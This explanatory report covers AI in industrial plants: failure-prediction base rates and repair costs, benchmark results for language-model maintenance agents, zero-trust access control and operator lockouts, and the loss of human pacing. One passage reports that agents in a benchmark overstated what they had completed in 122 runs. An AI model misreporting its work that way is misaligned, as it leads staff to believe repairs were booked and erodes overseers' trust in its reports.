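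Other models estimate the probability that the machine will fail within a set period. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) uses this approach, with an alarm when the probability reaches a fixed threshold. It also measures the lead time between the alarm and the failure, which matters because two days' warning is not much help if a new bearing takes three weeks to arrive.

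After the alarm, someone opens a work order, which tells a crew what to repair and when, and an operator eventually stops the pump. A plant could remove the person at any of these steps:

| Step | Who or what usually decides | What happens without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Score the readings | Software with fixed limits | A learned model replaces the limits |
| Judge whether the alarm is real | A maintenance engineer | Every score above the threshold counts as a fault |
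| Open a work order | A maintenance planner | Software files the order and reserves the parts |
| Choose the date | The planner and the operators | Software removes the pump from that day's pumping plan |
| Reduce the load | An operator | The model slows the pump |
| Shut the pump down | An operator, or a fixed limit in an emergency | The model stops the pump |

A mistaken work order wastes time and money, but a planner can cancel it before the crew arrives. Reducing the load and shutting down are closed-loop actions that affect the pump immediately. Many large machines already shut down automatically when their vibration passes a written limit. It would be new for a learned model to stop a pump today because it predicts a failure in three weeks.

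Slowing the pump is a milder response and can give the crew time to arrive, but the pump then delivers less water. In a heat wave many pumps run hot at once, and a single model monitoring all of them could slow them on the evening when the towns need the most water.

### Ten failing pumps in a thousand

Suppose a water company has 1,000 pumps, of which 10 will fail within the next 30 days. Its detector has 90 percent sensitivity, so it flags 9 of the 10. It also raises false alarms on 5 percent of the 990 healthy pumps, or about 50.

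| | Will fail | Will not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| No alarm | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The probability that a flagged pump will really fail is 9/58.5, or about 15 percent. In general, with sensitivity s, false-alarm rate f and base rate b (the share of pumps that will fail), it is:

P(failure given alarm) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Healthy pumps outnumber failing ones 99 to 1, so false alarms on 5 percent of the healthy pumps outnumber correct alarms on 90 percent of the failing ones. For half the alarms to be real, the company would need to cut its false-alarm rate to 0.9 percent. CISA and its partners therefore advise owners to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of real positives.

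This problem can be hard to see in test results when failures are common in the test data. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) classed an engine as needing immediate maintenance if its predicted RUL was 30 cycles or less. The model caught 24 of the 25 engines that needed maintenance and raised 3 false alarms, so 89 percent of its alarms were right. Its miss rate and false alarm rate were both 4 percent. At the same rates, the water company would get about 10 real alarms and 40 false ones, so only 20 percent would be right.

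The period that a false alarm rate covers also matters. If the 5 percent applied to each day instead of each month, and each day's false alarms were independent, 79 percent of healthy pumps would set off at least one false alarm within 30 days. *A Transferable Autologistic Model* counts a continuous false alarm once, however long it lasts, so its counts would not be comparable with those of a system that counts every bad reading.

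Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) tested a failure predictor on naval ship systems with threshold settings from 1.5 to 10.5. Settings between 7.5 and 9 gave a good balance in the company's fault scenarios, but a poorly chosen setting could produce too many false alarms. An engineer therefore has to choose the threshold and cannot do so on accuracy alone.

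### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Let p be the probability of failure, C_f the cost of a failure and C_i the cost of intervening. If the company waits, its expected loss is p × C_f. If it repairs the pump now, and the repair reliably prevents the failure, it pays C_i. Repairing is cheaper on average when:

p × C_f > C_i, or p > C_i / C_f

If a repair costs $5,000 and a failure costs $50,000, the company should repair any pump with more than a 10 percent chance of failing. The flagged pumps in the example each have a 15 percent chance, so the company should repair them all, even though most are healthy. The repairs cost $292,500 and prevent $450,000 in failures.

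The answer depends heavily on the assumed costs:

| Repair | Failure | Act above | Result of repairing every flagged pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $50,000 | 10% | Saves $157,500 |
| $5,000 | $32,500 | 15.4% | Breaks even |
| $5,000 | $20,000 | 25% | Loses $112,500 |
| $10,000 | $50,000 | 20% | Loses $135,000 |

The detector is the same in every row. If the company believes a failure costs $50,000 when it costs $20,000, it will waste money every month even with a perfectly calibrated model, and no one will be able to detect the mistake from the model's accuracy figures.

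The decision also depends on whose costs are counted. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) studied a company that maintains industrial equipment at a fixed price. Its average costs, in rescaled euros, were 73 for preventive maintenance, 104 for a failure and 207 for a major overhaul. If a preventive visit's only benefit were avoiding one failure, the visit would be worthwhile for the company when the probability of that failure was above 73/104, or about 70 percent. The machine's owner, who also loses production when it stops, might want the visit at 10 percent.

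Both kinds of mistake have consequences that are easy to overlook. Replacing a healthy pump wastes its remaining life and takes it out of service, which leaves less spare capacity if another pump breaks. The work can also damage the machine, and Vanderschueren and colleagues note that maintenance sometimes causes the failure it was meant to prevent. Wrongly deferring a repair can injure someone, cut off a town's supply, or let a worn bearing wreck the shaft. The risk increases if the company drops its routine inspections because the model rates most pumps as healthy. If a new kind of fault then lowers the detector's sensitivity to 50 percent, five pumps will fail without warning every month instead of one.

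The company can often inspect a pump before repairing it. Suppose an inspection costs $500 and is always accurate. Inspecting all the flagged pumps costs $29,250 and repairing the nine bad ones costs $45,000, for a total of $74,250, compared with $292,500 for repairing every flagged pump. This is a strong practical reason to have an engineer inspect flagged pumps before they are repaired, at least where the pump will last until the engineer gets there.

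*RESCUE* (2026) applied similar cost accounting to monitors that watch robots for signs of failure. One monitor caught 88 percent of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 7.25 percent, above its 5 percent target. Acting on its alarms would have been worthwhile only if that rate had been about 1 percent or less. For the water company, the break-even rate is 8.2 percent when a failure costs $50,000 and 2.7 percent when it costs $20,000.

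### What a repair hides

Suppose the crew replaces the bearing on a flagged pump, and the pump runs for another year. The repair may have prevented a failure, or the pump may have been healthy already. Nobody can observe what the pump would have done without the repair, so the company cannot count the failures it has avoided.

Repairing the flagged pumps also spoils the data for the next model. If the crew repairs all 58 or so, nine of the ten coming failures never happen, and the month's records contain only the one the model missed. If engineers then label the repaired pumps as healthy and retrain, the new model can learn that heavy vibration is harmless. Labelling them all as failures would also be wrong, since about 50 were healthy. Having the crew record the condition of each part they remove helps, although a worn bearing doesn't show when the pump would have failed.

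Early replacement can also make machines look less durable than they are. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) explains that when a company replaces all its machines on a fixed date, it never learns how long the survivors would have lasted. If it averages only the lifetimes that ended in failure, it will underestimate how long machines last and replace them too often. The paper uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard statistical method that also counts machines removed before they failed. Say one of ten pumps fails in month 4, the company removes a healthy one in month 6, and another fails in month 8. The two failed pumps lasted six months on average. The estimator multiplies the share of pumps in use that survived each failure, 9/10 × 7/8, and estimates that 79 percent of pumps last beyond eight months.

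Statistical methods cannot fully make up for missing data from the end of machines' lives. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) calculates how much information is lost when engineers see only the first part of each machine's life. For wear that resembles a bearing's, engineers who watch machines for only the first half of their lives need 32 times as many machines as if they watched them until failure, because most of the useful signal comes late. For another type of wear, which grows exponentially, the first 60 percent of the lifetime retains 96 percent of the information. These figures come from a mathematical model and will not hold exactly in a plant, but they show why a large archive of healthy readings may do little to help predict failure.

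Past maintenance decisions also bias the records. If a company has always serviced its most troublesome machines most often, frequent servicing will appear to go with frequent failures. Vanderschueren and colleagues tried to correct for this using more than 4,000 past maintenance contracts. Their model estimated how many failures and overhauls each machine would have at different service frequencies, then chose the cheapest frequency, a decision the company had made under its existing policy. They report that this produced more cost-effective schedules than ordinary prediction or treating all machines alike. The correction works only if the data include everything that influenced both the servicing and the failures. That assumption fails if, for example, a technician hears a rattle and books an extra visit without recording why.

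A randomised trial would avoid this, but Vanderschueren and colleagues consider it hard to arrange in maintenance. A water company could try one on pumps that have a working spare, repairing some flagged pumps and only watching others. But with a 15 percent chance of failure, ten unrepaired pumps would produce only one or two failures a month.

### Results from working equipment

PG&E, a large California utility, began using a learned model several years ago to look for failing equipment. It completed tests of the algorithm in July 2021. One aim was to predict failures within 30 days among 900,000 transformers. In May 2026 it opened a monitoring centre where learned models scan data from more than 5.5 million sensors. The models flag unusual signals, and a trained team reviews them and decides whether to send a crew. Previously, according to PG&E (2026), crews responded after something had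 gone wrong.

In Nevada County, a crew investigating a small anomaly found melted insulation on a transformer, which they replaced. PG&E estimates that the fault could have started a 17-acre fire and caused up to $1.4 million in damage. The company says it intercepted 17 potential ignitions in high-risk areas in 2025 and has saved about $6 million in operating costs since it began building the system.

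The crew saw the melted insulation, which is good evidence that this alarm was real. The size of the fire is an estimate, because the fire did not happen. The figures come from PG&E itself, which does not say how many crews found nothing wrong or how many failures the models missed, so they cannot be put into the table for the 1,000 pumps.

*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes more fully how alarms led to work, although in a data centre. For one month, a machine-learning model checked more than 10,000 graphics processors every 20 minutes for signs of failure. Each alert could lead staff to move computing jobs, run diagnostics and inspect the hardware, so the developers set the threshold to maximise the share of alerts that were correct while still catching a minimum share of failures. They retrained the model on the latest 100 days of data and released a new version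 only if enough of its alerts were correct in validation. They report the share of alerts that were correct but not the share of failures caught, because the total number of failures is confidential.

The Australian utility Essential Energy planned to replace a written rule with a learned model that reads field crews' notes. Its automated checks found safety-related information in 59 percent of cases, and it expected the model to find it in 76 percent, according to iTnews' *Essential Energy turns to AI for safety inspections*. Without a false-alarm rate, it is hard to say how much extra work the model would create. Other utilities use AI to decide which repairs come first, but Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* that uneven results and poor records are limiting wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system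 had read or why it acted.

### Language-model agents in maintenance

Language-model agents could take over several steps in the chain, starting with the engineer's job of building the prediction model. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) gave agents two hours and data from some machines, then tested the finished predictors on machines the agents had never seen. Across 24 public datasets, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, built predictors with on average 43 percent less error than two simple reference models. It also beat most of the published methods tested. In 8.6 percent of its runs, however, its predictor was worse than the reference, so a plant would still need to test each one on machines held back from training.

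The same study casts doubt on many published RUL results. Researchers using a well-known set of simulated engines usually count any remaining life above 125 cycles as 125. Under that convention, three of four published methods had errors of about 14 to 19 cycles. When predicting the true remaining life, all four had errors of 31 to 37 cycles. Even for engines within 125 cycles of failure, the errors were 25 to 34 cycles, which would make a rule such as "service the engine at 30 cycles" very unreliable.

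Many plants do not let their data leave the site, so they would need a model that runs on their own computers. One such model, Qwen3.6, failed to deliver a working predictor in 17 of 58 runs. Chen and colleagues found that it failed more often when they gave it the best agent's written plans.

An agent can also interpret the results of other diagnostic software, as a maintenance engineer would. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven language models on faults in a simulated chemical plant. They were right 65 percent of the time alone and 77 percent when given a diagnosis from a small conventional statistical model, but that model was right 83 percent of the time by itself. The language models went wrong mostly by ignoring correct diagnoses. In 295 cases the statistical model was right where they had been wrong alone, and in 140 of those they still gave a wrong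 answer after seeing its diagnosis. A plant that compared such an agent only with the language model alone might not notice that its diagnoses had become less accurate than the statistical model's.

There is still little evidence on how well AI agents raise alarms. In *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), an agent raised one false alarm and one redundant alarm in 20 tests on mostly healthy signals. One false alarm in 20 tests is 5 percent, but with so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well below 1 percent to about 25 percent. For the 990 healthy pumps, that range runs from a handful of false alarms to almost 250.

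*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on the longer chain from sensor data to work orders, with 141 tasks based on cooling equipment in a real data centre. One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use from readings that are all zero because the chiller was off, and the right response is that there is not enough data. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65 percent of the tasks. A much smaller model completed 15 of 20 sensor-data tasks but only 2 of 36 involving work orders. In about 880 recorded runs, the researchers found 122 cases where an agent overstated what it had completed. In a plant, this could lead staff to believe a repair was booked when it was not.

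Those models date from 2025, and later results are better. In Li, Feng and colleagues' *PHMForge* (2026), the best combination of model and software solved 81 percent of 99 maintenance tasks. Most failures came from doing the steps in the wrong order or stopping too early. The success rate fell by 21 percentage points when agents had to find the relevant data themselves.

Better-organised data can help as much as a better model. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) reports raising the success rate on 139 of the AssetOpsBench tasks from 65 to about 82 percent by having the language model write only a database query and leaving the counting and matching to the database. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's company makes a graph database. Hand-written programs with no language model reached 99 percent, although the developers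 had written them for these types of question. A plant may therefore not need an agent for routine steps such as finding a pump's last three repairs.

### What the generator's owner should specify

The fictional generator assessment from CISA and its partners is a useful starting point for a specification. Besides the 30-day warning, the owner wants 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and a 10 percent improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. The assessment requires "reliable" detection and says that false alarms should be rare and come with context, so that they do not wear out the operators. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, but a failure that the model misses could easily cost more.

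An owner could turn these aims into terms that someone can check. The numbers in the second column are illustrative:

| In the fictional assessment | A more testable version |
|---|---|
| Detect potential failures 30 days ahead | Detect at least 80 percent of failures 30 days ahead, and investigate every miss |
| False alarms are rare and provide context | At most one false alarm per generator per year, with the readings that caused it |
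| Risk of premature replacement | Agreed costs for early replacement and for missed failures, reviewed every year |
| 25 percent less downtime | 25 percent less than similar generators without the AI, over a period fixed in advance |
| No rule on who may act | The model recommends, a planner opens work orders, and only operators change the load |

The period has to be long because failures are rare. Suppose the owner has 40 generators that together fail ten times in an average year. A 25 percent improvement would reduce that to seven or eight failures, but chance alone typically moves the yearly count by about three in either direction, so a single year's result, good or bad, would prove very little.

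In a separate example, the agencies give a predictive-maintenance system read-only access to plant data. They recommend logging its inputs and outputs and using a statistical check to catch unusual downtime predictions. With read-only access, the system cannot slow or stop the generator itself, but its recommendations can still lead to the generator being taken out of service if another program automatically turns them into work orders.

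## What happens when software decides who may enter or command a plant?

A maintenance system can monitor the inlet pump's vibration but cannot stop the pump, because an administrator gave it read-only access. Plants make many such access decisions every day about people at the gate, laptops on the network and programs that send setpoints. Most of these decisions follow fixed lists. Newer systems evaluate each request as it arrives, and a learned model can do part of that evaluation in place of a guard, an administrator or a written rule.

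### Gates, networks and commands

At a waterworks, a badge reader unlocks the gate if the badge number is on its list. A guard watching the camera may also compare the person's face with the photo on file. A face-matching model can make this comparison instead, by computing how similar the two images are and checking the result against a threshold. The model is advisory if it alerts the guard to a mismatch, and closed-loop if it keeps the gate shut by itself.

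On the plant's network, a firewall passes only the traffic its rules allow, such as messages from the control room to the tank's PLC. Remote contractors often have to connect through a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only way in. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and three US government departments, strongly recommends jump hosts, partly because old equipment often cannot check who is connecting.

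A connected user still needs permission to send commands. Permissions can cover a single value in a PLC, so a contractor's laptop might be allowed to read the tank's level but not change its setpoint.

The barriers to entering a plant and commanding it depend on one another. CISA counts physical access systems as operational technology and notes that plants commonly treat being on site as a second proof of identity, after a password. If the model at the gate fails to recognise an operator wearing a respirator, that operator can be locked out of the control-room console as well as the plant.

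### From a list to a score

With fixed lists, anyone already inside tends to be trusted. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020, compares this to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted. Under zero trust, the system evaluates each request for access, even one from inside the company's network.

NIST divides access control among three components. A policy engine decides whether to grant a request. A policy administrator turns the decision into instructions, and an enforcement point, such as a gateway in front of the PLC, opens or closes the connection. The instructions travel on a control plane, in the original networking sense. When an operator asks to change the tank's setpoint, the gateway holds the request until the engine has decided. The gateway then monitors the session and can end it early.

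The engine can require that every condition on a list be met, or it can calculate a weighted score and compare it with a threshold. It can also use the user's history. In one of NIST's examples, a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day sets off an alert by opening more than 100.

In access control, a model can learn from past sessions what is normal for each user and rate how far a new session departs from it. Previously, an administrator decided in advance what each role could do, and perhaps an analyst read the logs afterwards.

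For example, the waterworks might use this score:

S = 0.4I + 0.3D + 0.3B

I is confidence in the user's identity, D is the condition of the device, and B is the learned model's rating of how normal the behaviour is, each scored from 0 to 100. Engineers chose the weights and require a score of 50 to read the level and 70 to change the setpoint.

| Session | Identity | Device | Behaviour | Score |
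|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on an ordinary shift | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Same operator after a water main bursts | 90 | 90 | 10 | 66 |
| Thief with the operator's password and phone, on a quiet night | 90 | 20 | 80 | 66 |

After the burst, the operator opens rarely used screens and changes a dozen setpoints in five minutes, so the behaviour rating falls sharply. The operator can then watch the tank drain but cannot change its setpoint. The thief gets the same rating, so no threshold can admit the operator and refuse the thief. A written rule allowing operators to change setpoints from the control-room workstation would distinguish them, but it would also admit a thief who had taken over that workstation, whom the behaviour rating might have detected.

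CISA calls this kind of statistical baseline highly effective in OT, where activity changes relatively little, provided the learning period covers every way the plant operates. A model trained in June and July has no record of a winter freeze or the annual shutdown, when dozens of contractors log in. Engineers can instead specify the valid range of behaviour, as they would for a simple safety system. CISA also recommends involving operators to reduce false alarms.

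### From an alert to a disconnected device

A low trust score, or a high anomaly score from the learned model, can lead to several responses. Only the first is advisory.

| Response | Who or what usually decided before | Effect on the operator after the burst |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the security staff | An analyst or a fixed alarm rule | None |
| Ask for another proof of identity | A fixed login rule | A short delay |
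| Reduce the session to read-only | An administrator who set the permissions | Can see the level but not change the setpoint |
| End the session | An administrator or a fixed time limit | Loses both until the next login |
| Cut the device off the network | A person following an incident plan | Everyone who uses the device loses it |

The effect of the last response depends on which device the software isolates. Isolating the tank's PLC does little immediate harm, as with the broken link to the model. If the software isolates a networked level sensor, the PLC may go on using the last reading. Suppose that reading was 56 percent, the setpoint is 60, and a valve opening of 40 percent matches demand. The PLC opens the valve 8 points at once and then 0.8 points more every minute, because the error it calculates stays at 4 points. The real level reaches the 95 percent shut-off in about an hour.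 An engineer can prevent this by making the PLC reject old readings, but the security software would need a way to check whether anyone had done so.

CISA wants plants to define in advance when and where to disconnect equipment and which people have the authority to do it. Shutting down the process may be the safest choice if an intruder reaches the safety network, but the plant may be able to keep running if the intruder is on an engineering workstation disconnected from the process. CISA also warns that blocking can interfere with operators' work or compromise a safety-critical process if its scope isn't chosen carefully.

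### When the refused user is the operator

When an office system wrongly locks out an accountant at midnight, the work can usually wait until morning, but a plant keeps running while its operator tries to log in. If a tank is losing 4 points of level every ten minutes, it will lose 12 during a half-hour lockout. That is probably tolerable for a tank, but some chemical processes would be out of control long before then.

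According to *Industrial communication networks* (IEC, 2013), part of the IEC 62443 standards on the security of industrial control systems, protecting a control system from attack should never put at risk the services and functions a plant depends on, including emergency procedures. It adds that office security measures, as companies often install them, can put these at risk.

ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an industry alliance's guide to the series, lists the essential functions as the safety instrumented functions, the control functions, and the operator's ability to see and manipulate the equipment. Engineers call the failure of these functions loss of protection, loss of control and loss of view, respectively. FirstEnergy's operators had a partial loss of view in 2003 when their alarms froze, though no security system was involved.

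Access control must not stop a plant's essential functions, which must continue even if the firewall around their part of the plant blocks all traffic. However, ISAGCA notes that a security measure may impair an essential function of a high-availability system if a risk assessment supports it, so the owner has some room for judgement.

The part of the series on individual components, published by the International Society of Automation (ISA), applies the principle to logins. Components must be able to lock out a user after repeated failed attempts, but plants should not use automatic lockout on workstations where operators must respond immediately in an emergency. The manual for PLCnext industrial controllers gives a similar warning. *Account Use Policies* (2019), from the US research organisation MITRE, also advises considering safety and availability before setting such limits. All three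 concern fixed limits on login attempts, but a score from a machine-learning model can lock out the same operator for less obvious reasons.

ISA also describes a supervisor override, which lets an operator act quickly in unusual conditions without logging in again under a more powerful account. ISA requires the override only at the upper two of its four security levels, which are meant for defence against more capable attackers, so an owner who buys equipment certified to level 2 cannot assume that it has one. At the highest level, components must also support approval by two people for actions with serious consequences, such as changing a critical setpoint. ISA says not to use two-person approval for an emergency shutdown.

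Guidance differs somewhat on how far zero trust should reach. In a paper summarised by ISA, ISAGCA recommends keeping it away from essential functions. CISA emphasises emergency access, which it calls "non-negotiable", and suggests "break-glass" accounts with short lifespans and strict auditing. These accounts are useful only if they bypass the learned score, because otherwise the model may block them for the same reason it blocked the operator.

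### One lockout a day

Suppose a water company has 200 privileged sessions a day, in which users can change settings, and its access software wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of them. That is one lockout a day. If 2 percent of sessions take place during emergencies, and the software errs equally often in those, about seven of the year's lockouts will happen during emergencies.

The error rate is unlikely to stay the same, because people behave unusually in emergencies. The last column below is based on an assumed rise to 5 percent.

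| Sessions | Number a year | Wrongly blocked at 0.5 percent throughout | Wrongly blocked if the emergency rate is 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71,540 | 358 | 358 |
| Emergency | 1,460 | 7 | 73 |
| All | 73,000 | 365 | 431 |

Emergency lockouts rise tenfold, but the overall error rate increases only from 0.5 to 0.59 percent. A supplier could report either figure as "about half a percent", so the buyer needs a separate rate for emergencies.

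The lockouts are also likely to happen together, because an event that makes one operator's behaviour look strange will probably do the same to the rest of the shift. If the errors were independent, the chance of blocking at least one person in an emergency involving 20 sessions would be about 10 percent at the lower rate and 64 percent at the higher one.

Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake, as it did for the pump repairs. Suppose the software stops one real intruder a year and locks out 365 legitimate users. If an ordinary lockout costs $200 in lost time, the year's total is $73,000, far less than the $1 million in damage the intruder could have caused. But that total leaves out any harm to the plant during the seven emergency lockouts, and one of those could cost as much as the intrusion. This is a good reason to ask for another proof of identity before refusing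 anyone, since a genuine operator can usually provide one in seconds and the thief with the stolen phone may not be able to.

NIST expects such a system to refuse some people wrongly when a company first installs it, and describes a period of tuning the weights and thresholds. During this period the software can be advisory only, recording whom it would have blocked. A one-month trial would include only about 120 emergency sessions, though, so even at the 5 percent rate it would produce only about six mistakes to learn from. The company can find more by running the model on logs from past emergencies. Past logs are more useful here than they were for the valve policy at Yokkaichi, because any legitimate session the model would have refused is clearly a mistake, even without a simulator.

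### Failing open and failing closed

The access software can also stop working. NIST warns that a whole organisation may be unable to function if its policy engine becomes unreachable, for example because a cloud provider accidentally takes it offline. Each enforcement point then needs a default, either to fail open and let requests through without a decision or to fail closed and refuse them.

Failing open everywhere would give an attacker a reason to crash the engine. Failing closed everywhere would turn a software fault into a loss of view and control across the plant. A waterworks could choose a default for each access point:

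| Access point | Default if the engine fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exit from the pump hall | Open | People must be able to get out |
| Entrance from the street | Closed, with a key held by the guard | A guard can check visitors |
| Operator's screen in the control room | Open, for staff already on site | Operators must keep view and control |
| Contractor's remote connection | Closed | The work can usually wait |
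| AI agent's permission to change setpoints | Closed | The PLC can hold a setpoint without the agent |

The third row depends on the locked doors and the guard to keep strangers away from the console. The last row is safe only if the setpoint the PLC holds is still sensible. CISA recommends that each section of the network be able to run without outside connections, which would also require a local copy of the access rules for essential work.

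Encryption can also create this problem, though less obviously. CISA says digital signatures are generally safer than full encryption for control messages because, when a certificate expires, a controller can still read a signed message sent in the clear but may be unable to read an encrypted one.

### AI agents as users

ISA's 2018 component standard counts software processes as users, alongside people and devices, so its rules on identity, permissions and logs also apply to a language-model agent.

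An AI agent that prepares a tank for inspection could use the operator's login, which would be quick to set up. But if the setpoint then dropped to 30 percent at two in the morning, the log would name the operator whether the operator or the agent had changed it. If the agent has its own account, the log shows which of them made the change. The log should also record who gave the agent the task, since either the request or the agent's choice of action could be wrong.

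The agent's permissions can be much narrower than an operator's. It needs to read the calendar, the demand forecast and the tank level, and to draft a work order. It might only be allowed to propose a setpoint. If the owner lets it change the setpoint itself, the permission could cover only this tank, values from 30 to 60 percent, and Thursday from eight until noon. CISA calls temporary permission "just-in-time" access, and says operators often use it to restrict remote suppliers to maintenance periods.

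An expiry time can also cause problems. If the inspection crew leaves at ten past twelve, the agent no longer has permission to raise the setpoint, and the tank stays at 30 percent. The broken link in the earlier example caused the same problem. An operator or a written schedule in the PLC should control refilling, so that it does not depend on the agent's permission.

The agent also should not be able to change permissions, including its own. NIST warns that anyone who can configure the policy engine can disrupt operations by mistake, and says every change should be logged and open to audit. In 2020, it called how AI tools should authenticate themselves to these systems "an open issue." A program may need only a digital key where a person needs a password and a second proof of identity. An outsider who steals the key or tricks the agent can do whatever the agent is allowed to do.

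Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13 percent of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications. Of those organisations, 97 percent lacked proper access controls for AI. The breaches were at the company level, not in plant equipment. The article does not report how many organisations without a breach also lacked the controls, so the figures don't show how much the controls would have helped.

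### Current practice

Plants appear to be cautious about letting AI change their networks. A market survey by the IT services company Advania, reported by the Finnish electronics publication ETN, found that AI has very little independent authority over industrial networks. Timo Lindfors, who runs Advania's network business, knows of no Finnish OT network where AI makes changes without human approval. AI helps monitor the network, identify faults and plan changes, and a specialist then makes each change or lets the AI make it.

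Lindfors, giving one supplier's view of one country, says customers first want to know what the AI proposes to do, why, and what the risks are. Many critical sites already require a second specialist to check changes people make, and he wants equivalent control over AI, including a plan for reversing its changes. He expects plants to start with tasks whose effects they can contain and to loosen the limits as results come in.

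Suppliers quoted by Food Engineering give similar advice. The technology chief of Xona Systems, which sells remote-access products, recommends isolating AI tools from production equipment and having a person approve any change they suggest. Scott Reynolds, a former president of ISA, argues that plants following IEC 62443 should face little risk from AI embedded in their control products. Under these standards, a plant has separate zones with only listed connections between them, so an AI function cannot reach the internet unless someone has permitted it. These restrictions do not prevent the AI from sending a bad command within its own zone.

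Full zero trust is still some way off for much of this equipment. NERC's *Zero Trust Security for Electric Operations Technology* (2023) advises grid companies to build on their existing barriers rather than remove them, and says the industry still has to develop suitable equipment, software and procedures. According to CISA's April 2026 guide, most OT networks still operate without authentication or encryption.

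The CISA, NIST and IEC 62443 documents explain how automated blocking could go wrong, but give no counts of intruders stopped or operators locked out in working plants. Advania's survey, as ETN reports it, has no such counts either. The closest evidence is an anecdote in Food Engineering about an IT team that secured a plant's SCADA server so tightly that the team locked itself out and had to reinstall the system. Because people made that mistake with conventional settings, it is weak evidence of how often a learned score would lock out legitimate users.

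## What is lost when decisions no longer wait for a person?

An operator setting the tank level for a hot evening has to check the forecast, choose a level, such as 80 percent, and type it in, which takes a few minutes. Human pacing is the limit on how fast decisions can be made and carried out when a person must make or approve each one. Advisory AI leaves this limit in place, although operators may work faster with a recommendation. Closed-loop AI removes it for whatever decision the model has taken over, such as the choice of setpoint. This also removes the delay that came with human decisions, only some of which protected the plant.

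### What the delay did

When decisions waited for a person, people had time to notice errors. An operator who types 30 instead of 80 may see the slip before pressing enter, and if the operator misses it, a colleague has half an hour to notice the level falling.

Slow decisions also kept the number of changes down. Suppose an operator changes the setpoint four times in an eight-hour shift, and each change has a 0.5 percent chance of being badly wrong. The chance of at least one bad setpoint in a shift is about 2 percent. A model that sends a new setpoint every ten minutes makes 48 changes in the same shift, and at the same error rate that chance rises to 21 percent. (In fairness, a model that decides every ten minutes can also correct its own mistake ten minutes later.)

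When decisions waited for a person, neighbouring operators had time to coordinate. If two towns draw on the same supply main and both refill their tanks at six o'clock, the pressure drops for everybody. The two operators can solve this with a phone call, even without a written procedure.

Finally, decisions used to be spread over people who make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of bad setpoints, and their misses are independent, only 1 percent get past both. A second copy of the model that produced a bad setpoint will probably approve it. People are not fully independent either, since they may have had the same training and be looking at the same faulty screen, but they are more independent than two copies of the same model.

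A machine can reproduce some of this:

| What the delay did | What a machine can do instead | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Left time to notice errors | Announce each setpoint ten minutes before using it | Somebody or something that checks during the ten minutes |
| Limited the number of changes | Obey a written cap, such as four changes an hour | Nothing, if engineers choose a sensible cap |
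| Let neighbours coordinate | Send planned changes to the neighbour's system | A way to discuss what the designers did not foresee |
| Spread decisions over different people | Compare several models of different design | Independence, if the models learned from the same data |
| Kept a decision waiting while the operator was busy elsewhere | Skip the wait | Nothing |

Engineers already build deliberate delays into conventional equipment. A backup relay waits a fraction of a second so that the relay nearest the fault can trip first. Transformers that adjust voltage in steps have a delay and a dead zone, a range in which they do nothing, which Bialek (2026) explains as a way to avoid unnecessary operation. A timer is therefore easy to build, but it is harder to replace whatever the person was doing during the wait.

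### The time budget

A person can only prevent harm if there is enough time. Somebody has to detect the problem, work out what it is and act, all before the process reaches its limit:

t_detect + t_diagnose + t_act < M / r

M is the margin between the present value and the limit, and r is how fast the process is using it up. The time to act includes the time the equipment needs to respond.

Suppose the tank is at 25 percent and must not drop below 20. If a small leak lowers the level by 0.5 points a minute, it reaches that limit in 10 minutes. If the pipe below the tank splits and the level falls by 5 points a minute, it reaches the limit in 1 minute. An operator who needs 2 minutes to notice, 4 to find the cause and 2 to shut an isolating valve takes 8 minutes in total. The operator would stop the leak with 2 minutes to spare, but would shut the valve 7 minutes too late if the pipe had split.

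The same operator could handle any fall slower than about 0.6 (5/8) points a minute. To handle the split pipe, the water company could keep 40 points of margin instead of 5, but that would leave half the tank unusable on ordinary days. It could also fit a valve that shuts automatically when the level drops too fast, which a written rule can control. Or it could speed up the diagnosis with an advisory model. If the model identified the likely cause in ten seconds, the operator would need a little over 4 minutes in total. That would still be too slow for the split pipe, but it would double the range of leaks a person can handle.

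These figures assume a steady fall. If each loss makes the next one bigger, people have less time than the figures suggest. Say the tank loses 0.5 points in the first minute, 1 in the second, 2 in the third and 4 in the fourth. An operator who projected the first minute's trend would expect the margin to last 10 minutes, but it would be gone in less than three and a half.

### Eighty approvals an hour

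A human in the loop also needs enough time to review each decision. Suppose a model recommends settings for 20 pumps and blowers, each needs a decision every 15 minutes, and an operator takes 2 minutes to review one properly. That makes 80 decisions and 160 minutes of review every hour, so the company would need three people who did nothing else.

With only one operator, something else has to change:

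| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Spend less time on each decision | 45 seconds each, with no breaks |
| Review only some of them | 30 of the 80, or 37.5 percent |
| Decide less often | Every 40 minutes instead of every 15 |
| Cover fewer machines | 7 instead of 20 |

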